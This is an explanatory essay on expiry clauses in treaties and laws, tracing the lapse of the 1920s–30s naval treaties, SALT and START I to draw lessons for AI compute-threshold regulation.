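# Expiry clauses in arms control and security law, and what they imply for an AI compute threshold

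## How an expiry clause works and what the law says when time runs out

An expiry clause ends a treaty, a law or a single rule on a set date unless someone acts. In legislation it is usually called a sunset clause. If nobody acts by that date, the rule lapses, which means it ends because its term ran out rather than through repeal, withdrawal or breach. If a replacement comes later, the time in between is a gap. The gap is also a regulatory vacuum if no binding rule covers the activity during that time.

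People who favour expiry clauses expect a set end date to make the parties negotiate again, while critics expect the rule to end with nothing to replace it. Both have happened, but in some cases the parties kept observing a rule after it had formally expired.

The question matters for artificial intelligence because some laws and draft treaties regulate the largest systems by a number that becomes outdated. Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a training run at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above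 which a rule bans a training run, requires a licence for it or obliges the developer to report it. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. But better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so developers can train dangerous models with less compute than a fixed threshold, while cheaper hardware leads them to train ordinary models with more.

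### Four ways to write an ending

Treaty drafters have many formulas for duration. Four designs matter most, and they differ chiefly in what happens if everybody does nothing.

The simplest expiry clause sets a fixed end date. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes four time-limited agreements between 1957 and 1967 under which Taiwan received surplus American farm goods. Each new agreement changed the value of the goods, and some also changed which goods were included.

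Other treaties have an end date with an optional extension. New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that ended in February 2026, had a ten-year term, which the two governments could agree to extend by up to five years.

A third design, called a continuation clause, extends the term unless a party gives notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was set to last until at least the end of 1936, and would then have continued until two years after a party gave notice.

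The last type is the permanent treaty with a right of withdrawal. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* notes that the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines has unlimited duration, but a state may leave if it fully explains its reasons.

A rule with a hard end date or an optional extension lapses if the parties do nothing, and one unwilling party is enough to make it lapse. Under a continuing term or a permanent treaty, the rule stays in force by default, and a party that wants to end it must say so in a signed document.

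### What the Vienna Convention provides

The general rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which covers how treaties begin, operate and end. Under Article 54, a treaty can end under its own provisions, or at any time if all the parties consent. An expiry clause takes the first route, so the treaty ends on the expiry date without anyone having to declare it.

The parties can also move a fixed end date while the treaty is in force, since Article 39 lets them amend a treaty by agreement. The ordinary rules on concluding treaties apply to the amendment, including ratification where the states require it. An extension option spares them much of that process, because they accepted the option when they accepted the treaty. If both governments want a later date, the main practical difference between the two designs is therefore how much domestic politics they must get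 through to set it.

Under Article 70, termination frees the parties from having to perform the treaty but preserves the rights, obligations and legal situations that arose through carrying it out, unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. This preserves little of a limit on future conduct. A state that exceeded an arms ceiling during the treaty's last year still has to answer for the violation, but exceeding the same ceiling a day after the treaty ends is not a violation.

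Drafters can make some legal effects outlast the treaty or law itself. Helfer cites investment treaties that protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after termination. In domestic law, a savings clause similarly keeps orders or permits valid after the law behind them has lapsed. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the end of a treaty also doesn't affect duties that a state has independently under international law, which in practice means customary law. That can keep broad prohibitions in force, but it is hard to see how a numerical ceiling on warheads or FLOP could bind anyone as custom.

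Article 25 allows states to apply all or part of a successor treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty says so or they have agreed to this in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, provisional application ends for any state that notifies the others that it does not intend to become a party. Article 18 imposes a weaker obligation. It requires a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it will not join. Both articles can cover the months between signature and ratification, but only when the parties have a new text.

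A lapse differs in law from the other ways a rule can stop working, such as withdrawal, because it requires no notice, no reasons and no act by any party. Withdrawal by one party ends a two-party treaty but usually leaves a treaty among many states in force for the rest. Withdrawal clauses commonly require six or twelve months' notice, during which all obligations continue. Where a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, Article 56 presumes that a state may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Arms control treaties often also require the departing state to explain its decision. To withdraw from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, for instance, the United States or the Soviet Union had to name the "extraordinary events" that had put its supreme interests at risk, although each could judge for itself whether they had.

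Suspension temporarily releases the parties from performing the treaty but leaves their legal relationship intact, and Article 72 obliges them to refrain from acts tending to obstruct the treaty's resumption. This duty does not apply after a treaty lapses, because there is nothing to resume. After a breach, the broken rule stays in force. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, Article 60 entitles the other to end or suspend the treaty, but it may prefer to hold the offender to the terms.

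### Why negotiators put a date in

States often sign agreements without knowing how the gains will be divided. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that find out by living under the agreement. A limited term with a planned renegotiation lets them change the division once they have learned, and the greater the uncertainty, the more they should want one. Renegotiation is less useful when there is more noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, because the parties cannot easily tell from experience what the agreement is doing. Noise might be a serious problem for a compute threshold. If one country's AI industry pulled ahead under a shared limit, its rivals would have trouble telling whether the cause was the limit, chips or money.

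In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos treats the end date as insurance against events that nobody can foresee or control. The paper predicts that states will use finite terms more when uncertainty is high and when they are averse to risk, and less when such terms are more burdensome. A random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security supported these predictions. General treaty law offers little protection against such events. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a party can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

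Koremenos's best illustration is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which raised and steadied the world price by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose capacity was growing quickly, wanted flexibility. She thinks the parties could not have agreed on a permanent division. With a limited term, every country could accept its quota until the next round, and the parties redrew the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent under the 1983 agreement. The United States, which joined to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, would probably have stayed out of a permanent cartel.

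Once prices had recovered and the Cold War was over, nobody needed the cartel, so Koremenos counts its end as a success. A lapse is therefore not in itself a failure. The same reasoning applies to weapons or AI training only if the danger has passed by the expiry date. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* offers a rival account of why states choose the terms they do, giving a large role to the existing legal and institutional setting of the negotiations.

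The political scientist James Fearon makes a separate argument for short terms in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and the longer a deal will matter, the more it is worth holding out for a good one. Many scholars had held that a long shared future makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish cheating later. Fearon accepts this only as an account of enforcement.

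In his model two states can choose between two deals. State 1 gets *x* a year from the deal it prefers and only *y* from the other. State 2 gets 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*, so its preference is the reverse. Each waits for the other to concede, and while they wait they suffer yearly costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ from having no deal. Both discount the future at a rate *r*; a low *r* means that they care about it a great deal. If they do not settle at once, the average time to agreement is

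(*x* − *y*) / ( *r* [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)] ).

If *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and both costs are 5, the average wait is one year at a discount rate *r* of 10 percent and two years at 5 percent. It grows without bound as the rate approaches zero. The prize for holding out is the difference between the deals over all future time, worth (*x* − *y*)/*r*. As *r* falls, that prize grows, and conceding tomorrow becomes hardly worse than conceding today.

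Fearon finds the same pattern when cooperation brings benefits for only a limited period. The shorter the period, the sooner states settle on average. An expiry clause is slightly different, because the agreed terms end on the expiry date but the benefits of limiting arms do not. It still reduces the value of winning better terms. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an advantage worth 1 a year is worth 20 if it lasts forever and about 4.4 if it lasts five years. This holds as long as the next negotiation starts afresh. Fearon expects repeated bargaining to create precedents, and if the old terms become the starting point for the new ones, a state has reason to fight over a five-year deal almost as though it were permanent.

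Fearon's trade cases also help show whether deadlines push negotiators to agree. Deadlines that negotiators set for themselves were largely useless. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the authority that Congress had given the American negotiators ran out. The administration's failure to ask for more time may have convinced the other parties that the deadline was real. Congress's deadlines lost their force in the talks of the following decades. During the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three of them pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. One of those deadlines came with a possible two-year extension, which Fearon thinks may have made it less credible. This suggests that an optional extension can weaken the pressure to agree, though it may still be useful as a safety net.

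### Why a date can backfire

An expiry clause lets a party that would rather have no rule end it just by waiting. Under a permanent treaty, that party would have to give notice, keep complying until the notice period ended, and take the blame for leaving.

An expiry clause affects how states behave before the date arrives. Helfer observes that states which would prefer to cooperate invest less in compliance if they fear that their partners will leave, and a known end date gives them a specific time to expect it. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, which mathematically models countries that can invest in technology, finds that short contracts can be worse than no cooperation at all, because of what economists call hold-up. If a country invests early in cleaner technology, it can cut emissions cheaply by the next negotiation, so the others ask it for deeper cuts. Anticipating this, it invests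 less in the first place. If the parties can renegotiate, however, the same model yields the best possible outcome. Helfer sees a balance to strike, because exit terms that are too strict can stop states from agreeing at all or lead them to cheat when compliance becomes expensive.

The effect of a deadline depends on who would lose from a lapse. In a simple example, two countries, A and B, live under a limit that is about to expire, and both must sign to renew it. The numbers are what each country gets per year, in arbitrary units.

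| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit renewed on the present terms | 5 | 5 |
| Limit lapses, and both lose | 2 | 2 |
| Limit lapses, and B gains | 1 | 7 |

Suppose first that both countries would lose from a lapse. Until the expiry date, neither loses anything by stalling, since each collects its 5 whether or not the talks progress. From that date on, each loses 3 for every year of stalemate, so any division of the 10 units that leaves both with more than 2 is better than a lapse. B may ask for 6 and threaten to walk away, but walking away would hurt B as well. The deadline therefore gives both countries a reason to agree, as its advocates hope.

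Now suppose B expects to win an unrestricted race. Once the limit has lapsed, B is 2 a year better off and A is 4 worse off, so only A is under pressure to make a deal. A bargain is still possible, because the limit is worth 10 to the two countries together and the lapse only 8. A could offer B 7.5 and keep 2.5. But this works only if the treaty's terms can be divided unevenly, and a country may find it politically impossible to sign a treaty that gives its rival the higher ceiling. If B expected 9.5 from a lapse, any offer large enough to keep B in the treaty would leave A worse off than letting the limit lapse.

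Under a permanent treaty, B could still withdraw, but doing so openly might bring retaliation and lost goodwill. If B values these losses at 3 a year, leaving yields 4 after subtracting them and staying yields 5, so B stays. An expiry clause lets B avoid these losses by waiting for the treaty to lapse. The same deadline encouraged agreement when both parties stood to lose.

A continuation clause would protect A, because B would again have to give notice and bear the consequences. It would also remove the pressure to agree in the case where both lose, because the old terms would continue and either side could stall indefinitely at 5 a year.

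Real governments seldom know for certain which of these situations they are in. In another version of Fearon's model, each state knows how much it loses without a deal but can only guess how much the other loses. A state shows that it can bear the loss by holding out, and the state with less to lose holds out longer and tends to get better terms. Two states that would both lose from a lapse may therefore still let the treaty expire, each to show that it is not desperate, and sign a new one after a gap that harms them both.

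## The naval treaties that ended in 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and most of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which both limited warships, ended on 31 December 1936. The Washington treaty had a continuation clause, while the London treaty ended automatically except for one part that had no end date.

### What the treaties limited

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan had costly battleship programmes and uncertain economies. The Washington treaty (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre, and the parties agreed, with a few exceptions, to start none for ten years. Smaller warships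 such as cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons each, but a country could build as many as it liked. France and Italy each received 175,000 tons of capital ships, a third of the American or British allowance.

Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Naval History* explains that without forward bases, an American fleet would arrive in the western Pacific weakened, so a smaller Japanese fleet would have a better chance against it.

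The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and set ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies.

| Tonnage ceiling | United States | Britain and its empire | Japan | Japan as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60 |
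| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60 |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60 |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70 |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70 |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100 |

Japan had 69.75 percent of the American tonnage across the four classes added in 1930, slightly less than the 70 percent its naval staff had demanded. It got a lower ratio in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential. To soften this, the United States agreed to delay finishing its last heavy cruisers, so that Japan's ratio in that class would be 72.2 percent in 1935 and decline afterwards. The next conference was due in 1935, just before that decline began.

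Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the Emperor's help to get the treaty approved over the objections of the navy's chief of staff, Kanji Kato. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Kato's allies gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

### Two duration clauses with the same date

Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty stayed in force "until the 31st December, 1936" and continued after that date unless a party gave two years' notice. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five countries, which then had to meet within a year. No party could leave before the end of 1936, although a country at war could suspend most of its obligations.

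Missing the deadline for notice would have made little difference to a party. Notice given in March 1935 would have ended the treaty in March 1937.

Article 23 of the London treaty set the same end date but required no notice. It obliged the parties to meet in 1935 "to frame a new treaty" and provided that nothing in the old one would prejudice any party's position at that meeting. This second provision was an attempt to deal with the problem Fearon later described, in which old terms become the starting point for new ones. It also meant that Japan could reject the ratios outright.

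The article made two exceptions to the end date. Some rules on aircraft carriers would last as long as the Washington treaty, and Part IV, which covered submarine attacks on merchant ships, would "remain in force without limit of time".

### Japan gives notice

The ratios put Japan at little disadvantage while the United States built fewer ships than it was allowed. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, reports that at the end of 1933 Japan was 600 tons below its construction limit under the London treaty, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. President Franklin Roosevelt had just begun to close that gap, and in 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred new ships over eight years. Japan had almost no room under its limit to build more in response. According to Hall, a senior Japanese admiral told the American naval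 attaché in 1933 that his country would demand parity at the next conference: "If our demand is rejected, we shall return home."

Preliminary talks began in London in October 1934. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for the largest navies. By late November its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, had told an audience in Philadelphia that Japan would terminate the 1922 treaty, according to *No Ratios*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. Japan asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but none would, and it gave notice alone on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline.

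In the note he delivered with it, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and could not let the treaty continue. He promised that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement" and would work for a fairer agreement. But earlier that month, the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) had described senior naval officers joyfully sending the news by wireless to squadrons and bases.

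The American *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) pointed out that the limits would stay in force until the end of 1936, which left two years for negotiation. The notice period gave everybody a long warning while the old rules still applied, but nobody's position seems to have changed in that time.

### The conference of 1935–36

According to the U.S. State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*, the conference opened on 9 December 1935, early enough to satisfy both treaties. Japan again proposed the common upper limit and said it hoped the limit would be low enough to require substantial cuts in its own fleet.

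The chief American delegate, Norman Davis, set out the objection to equal navies in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. He argued that a country's security depended on distance, bases, coastline and overseas possessions as well as on ships. If a country with a naturally strong defensive position had a navy as large as its rivals', it would be far stronger than defence required. Kato thought this was irrelevant, and Hall quotes him as calling equality of armaments the prerogative of every independent nation.

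The telegrams summarised in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* show that Japan's navy wanted to leave the conference at once, while its Foreign Ministry wanted to avoid blame for a complete rupture. On 13 January the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that the foreign minister had prevailed, though the ambassador believed the two sides differed over tactics and agreed on the goal. Two days later the other delegations explained why they could not accept the common upper limit, and Japan withdrew.

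The treaties could oblige governments to hold a conference, and every party came, but they could not make the parties want the same outcome. The approaching end date did not worry them much either. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, American and British leaders were convinced they could win an arms race against Japan. The end of the Washington treaty would also free the United States to fortify its Pacific islands. Governments had wanted to save money on warships in the 1920s, but by the mid-1930s such spending seemed to help their economies recover. Roosevelt sent the head of the navy and a senior diplomat to the conference. The British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, took no part, although his predecessor had led the British delegation in 1930.

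The four remaining powers continued the conference. Davis told a Senate committee in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the existing limits and ratios. The ceilings on total tonnage would therefore have been at risk even if Japan had stayed. France wanted to make its agreement conditional on European political questions, and Italy declined to sign for the time being. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936.

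### A weaker treaty and bigger ships

The new text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited the size of each ship but not total tonnage. The limits were 35,000 tons for a battleship, 23,000 for an aircraft carrier and 2,000 for a submarine. Each party also had to announce its building programme every year and give details of each ship at least four months before starting work on it.

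Even these limits could rise. Battleship guns could not exceed 14 inches, but this would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty had failed to accept the lower limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest. If a country outside the treaty authorised or built an oversized ship, any party could notify the others and, after three months for consultation, exceed the limits itself. The treaty would end on 31 December 1942. The drafters planned another conference for 1941, but this time the parties could skip it if preliminary talks showed that it would be undesirable or impractical. Davis told the senators that Japan had denounced the Washington treaty because it was too rigid, and that a more flexible one might last longer.

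The negotiators meant the new treaty to start on 1 January 1937, the day after the old ones ended, but it needed all three ratifications and entered into force only on 29 July. That left a gap of almost seven months. For the first six months, a protocol required the signatories to tell one another about new ships but did not limit their size.

Britain began building two battleships, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, on the first day of the gap. Its designers had kept them within the 35,000-ton limit and given them 14-inch guns. In January 1937 Britain asked Japan to accept the same gun limit. *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (Hull, 1937) reports Japan's answer that it opposed limits on the size of weapons without limits on their number. Japan never accepted, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The United States put 16-inch guns on the *North Carolina*, a nominally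 35,000-ton ship begun in October.

Japan began building the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937. According to Navypedia, a reference site on warships, the Japanese navy had considered 24 designs in 1934 and 1935, ranging from 49,000 to 68,000 metric tons, and had largely settled the ship's main features by October 1935, two months before the conference opened. The finished battleship displaced about 72,000 tons fully loaded and more than 60,000 without fuel, the measure the treaties used. According to NavWeaps, the navy called the ship's 18.1-inch guns "special type 40 cm" (about 16 inches) to mislead foreign intelligence.

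The other powers suspected Japan was building large warships but could not find out the details. In June 1938 the three signatories used the escape clause to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. Two years later the United States began building the *Iowa*, the first of a class of that size. By then Europe was at war, and the conference planned for 1941 never met.

Battleships took years to build, so the effects of the lapse came slowly. The *Yamato* entered service on 16 December 1941, almost five years after the limits ended.

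### Did the end date cause the collapse?

The date was arguably to blame. It gave the treaties' opponents in Japan's navy an occasion to prepare for, and it opened every ratio to negotiation at once, in a much worse political climate than that of 1930. At the end of 1934, the U.S. State Department observed in a telegram that even the expectation of Japan's notice had "necessarily changed the scope of the conversations". The clauses also ended the ceilings for countries content with them. Britain and the United States would have kept the old limits, but they could not carry on under either treaty without Japan, and in March 1936 they settled for a private exchange of notes about keeping their navies equal.

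The evidence that Japan had already decided to leave is stronger. The Washington treaty ended because Japan chose to end it in writing, knowing that it would be the only country to do so. Japanese opposition to the treaty was also much older than the deadline. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace it among staff officers through the 1920s. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving made strategic sense for the navy as an institution, and that the real failure was that the government gave way, because of flaws in civil-military relations that went back to the nineteenth century.

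The *Yamato* designs support the same conclusion, though less firmly than they might seem to, because navies also draw up plans for contingencies. A May 1936 press report in Papers Past mentions that the admiralties of several leading powers had plans for ships of up to 57,000 tons. Still, a country that hoped to save the limits would hardly have settled on a battleship far above them before the conference began.

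The 1936 date probably delayed Japan's departure more than it caused it. Kato was publicly demanding equality by 1933, but the Washington treaty allowed no exit before the end of 1936. Under a permanent treaty with six or twelve months' notice, Japan could have left earlier. Because the London treaty ended automatically, Japan did not need to give a second notice, though it surely would have.

### The part that survived

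Part IV of the London treaty remained in force after the rest of the treaty expired. It required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before bringing the passengers, crew and ship's papers to safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a safe place only if the weather was suitable and land or another ship was near.

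According to the preamble of the 1936 treaty, the London treaty was about to expire "save for Part IV thereof". In November 1936 the signatories of the London treaty restated the rules of Part IV in a separate protocol and invited other countries to join. Japan signed the protocol ten months after walking out of the conference.

These rules stayed legally in force because they had no end date, but that was probably not the only reason they lasted. Part IV described its rules as established international law, so an end date would have made little sense. The rules also applied equally to every navy and placed no burden on them in peacetime, so no government had much reason to oppose them. Tonnage ratios, by contrast, ranked the countries and required them to give up ships, so Japan would have wanted to end them even if they had been permanent on paper.

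The rules on submarine warfare were still in force during the Second World War, but German and American submarines broke them by sinking merchant ships without warning.

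## SALT and START I: gaps covered by political promises

Between 1977 and 2009, three agreements limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) reached their intended end dates with no binding replacement. The two governments relied on political commitments, which are public but legally non-binding promises to keep observing a limit. Neither country immediately began work on weapons far beyond the old limits, as Japan had in 1937.

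### The five-year freeze of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines, for five years. The official American account, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, describes the freeze as a holding action. Each side could install newer missiles but could not significantly enlarge its silos. The limit on silo size kept the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with the SS-9, its largest.

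The freeze did not cover missiles on mobile launchers. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused. The American delegation then declared that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement.

According to the text in the National Academies collection, the agreement would end after five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner, and the parties had to keep negotiating. It had no continuation clause. A party could leave early on six months' notice.

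The two governments meant to avoid a gap. Under the 1974 plan in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*, a successor would take effect when the freeze ended in October 1977 and last until the end of 1985. By May 1977, American officials were warning that the successor might not be ready in time. A press report from that month in Papers Past mentions a belief that the two countries might agree to extend the deadline.

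### The promises of September 1977

The United States and the Soviet Union did not extend the agreement. On 22 September, Stars and Stripes (1977) reported, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance announced that the United States would let it expire on 3 October but would observe its provisions during the talks if the Soviet Union did the same. Moscow made the same conditional promise. Two days after Vance's announcement, the governments issued a joint statement, also covered by Stars and Stripes, reaffirming the ABM Treaty and the goal of a long-term accord. They promised to maintain the freeze only in their separate declarations.

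The separate form mattered because of American law. Congress disputed whether President Jimmy Carter could make such a promise alone. Its 1972 joint resolution, which passed the House 330 to 7 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*), had approved the Interim Agreement as a five-year limit. Critics could also point to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) explains that the act bars the executive from actions that "obligate the United States to disarm or to reduce or to limit" its forces in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with authority from Congress.

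Carter's defence rested on the word "obligate". The act does not forbid a statement of policy that creates no obligation. Bunn and Rhinelander, who both worked as government lawyers on arms control treaties, use this reasoning to defend arms cuts that later presidents made without a treaty. There was also a precedent from 1972, when Richard Nixon wanted to observe the two SALT agreements before Congress had approved them. The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* concluded that he could. The precedent does not quite fit, because Nixon was waiting for Congress to vote, whereas Carter was continuing a limit after the period that Congress had voted for.

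The argument that the president had the power to make the promise was that it obligated nobody. This also made the promise weak, because Carter, a later president or the Soviet government could drop it at any time.

The lapse caused little alarm, as the title of Time's *No panic, even though a SALT deadline expires* suggests. The negotiators seemed close to a deal. On 23 September Carter told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that they were very near agreement, according to the Soviet minutes in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977). Four days later Gromyko made concessions. The American minutes, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, show him offering to cut the overall ceiling on missile launchers and bombers from 2,400 to 2,250. Carter wanted a limit of 1,200 on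 missiles with multiple warheads, and Gromyko offered 1,250. Gromyko thought the talks had reached the "home stretch".

Fear of a lapse can hardly have led the Soviet Union to make these concessions, even though they came six days before the deadline. Vance had already announced that the United States would keep to the limits after 3 October if the Soviet Union did. The deadline may have helped to get the two governments to meet at that level at all.

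A month after the lapse, Vance told a closed hearing that the outlines of a new agreement were in sight (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978). Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, did not sign it until June 1979, and it never entered into force. The promise was meant to cover the last stage of the talks, but it had to hold for 21 months before the signing.

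### SALT II: limits without a treaty

SALT II allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads or bombers carrying cruise missiles. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States did not ratify the treaty. Carter and then Ronald Reagan agreed to comply anyway as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*).

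Reagan disliked SALT II but repeated the promise in 1982, just before a new round of talks. He later recalled wanting an atmosphere of restraint for those talks (Reagan Library, 1986). The promise covered both SALT II and the Interim Agreement, which had expired nearly five years earlier.

SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 if it had been in force. Some conservatives wanted Reagan to use the date to change the terms. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* argued that continuing to observe the treaty unconditionally would give Moscow no incentive to comply, and that Washington should insist on strict symmetry. In June 1985 Reagan announced that he would continue to observe the limits if the Soviet Union showed comparable restraint and corrected what he called its violations. The White House's *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on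 Soviet and United States* (Speakes, 1986) pointed out that he had then dismantled a Poseidon missile submarine, which made room for newer weapons under the ceilings. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reports that the Soviet government nevertheless accused Washington of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty.

Both governments still professed to observe the limits after the end of 1985. Reagan dropped them on 27 May 1986, announcing that the United States would now base its forces on the Soviet threat and not on "standards contained in the SALT structure". He explained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that he would not accept a double standard of compliance. The Soviet government denied having broken the treaty.

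Because the limits were only a policy, Reagan did not have to give the six months' notice that withdrawing from the Interim Agreement would have required while it was in force. The two countries still had a joint commission for SALT questions under the ABM Treaty, and in July the United States offered to hold a special session of it. By then the commission could only discuss a decision that had already been made without it.

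The United States did not exceed the limits immediately. On the day of the announcement, Reagan decided to retire two more Poseidon submarines, which the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported would keep the country in "technical compliance" for several months. In mid-November, *U.S. to Again Delay Breaking SALT II Limits* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that officials planned to postpone a breach until at least the next year. Two weeks later, however, another bomber with cruise missiles entered service and took the United States past the 1,320 ceiling.

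In 1977 members of Congress had questioned whether a president could keep the limits without Congress's approval. In the 1980s, by contrast, the House voted consistently to bind Reagan to the SALT II launcher limits, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). But before the autumn of 1987 the Senate had never gone beyond a non-binding resolution, so no law prevented him from exceeding them.

After the Interim Agreement lapsed in October 1977, no binding treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces until START I entered into force in December 1994, more than 17 years later. The political commitments covered almost nine of those years.

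### START I: fourteen months without inspectors

START I, signed in 1991, went further than the SALT agreements. It cut forces instead of freezing them, let each side send inspectors to the other's territory, and required both to share data about their weapons regularly. The parties could extend its 15-year term by five years at a time.

Extending START would have been the easy way to avoid a gap, but neither government wanted to do so. In April 2009, Medvedev and Obama declared in *Joint Statement by Dmitriy A. Medvedev, President of the Russian Federation* (2009) that START had fulfilled its purpose and that both countries had long since reached its maximum levels. START allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers. By mid-2009 the United States counted about 1,200 and Russia about 800. The presidents preferred to negotiate a new treaty with lower limits, and they had eight months from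 April to do it. Congressional officials quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009) said that the George W. Bush administration had not wanted to extend START either.

As December approached, negotiators worked for weeks on a legally binding "bridging mechanism" that would keep some verification going until a new treaty was in force. The Washington Times (2009) reported that they did not finish it in time. By 4 December, the treaty's last day, the presidents had produced only a short text, The White House's *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America* (2009), in which they promised "as a matter of principle" to keep working together in the spirit of START and to bring a new treaty into force as early as possible.

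This was vaguer than the 1977 promises, in which each side named the agreement whose provisions it would observe, and readers could interpret it in different ways. A White House spokesman had told reporters that what was in place would continue, and Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *START pact to be extended indefinitely as talks continue* (2009) reported that the treaty would remain in force. The Japan Times Weekly's *Expiring nuclear pact to continue* (2009) suggested that inspectors might be able to keep verifying the limits.

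The inspectors were already leaving. On 4 December the last 20 Americans left the missile plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, according to AFP's *US inspectors quit Russia missile plant as treaty ends* (2009). American teams had watched the plant's gates since the late 1980s, first under a treaty on shorter-range missiles. Russia built its long-range missiles there, including ones carried on mobile launchers. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that mobile missiles are very hard to find once they leave the plant, so counting them at the gate gave some confidence that Russia was not secretly building more.

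The visits to missile and bomber bases and the data exchanges that START required also stopped. In an article quoted by Bronk (2010), Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for verification, wrote that the United States could not inspect nuclear arms inside Russia for the first time in more than 20 years. A separate 1988 agreement, under which each country notified the other of missile launches, was unaffected.

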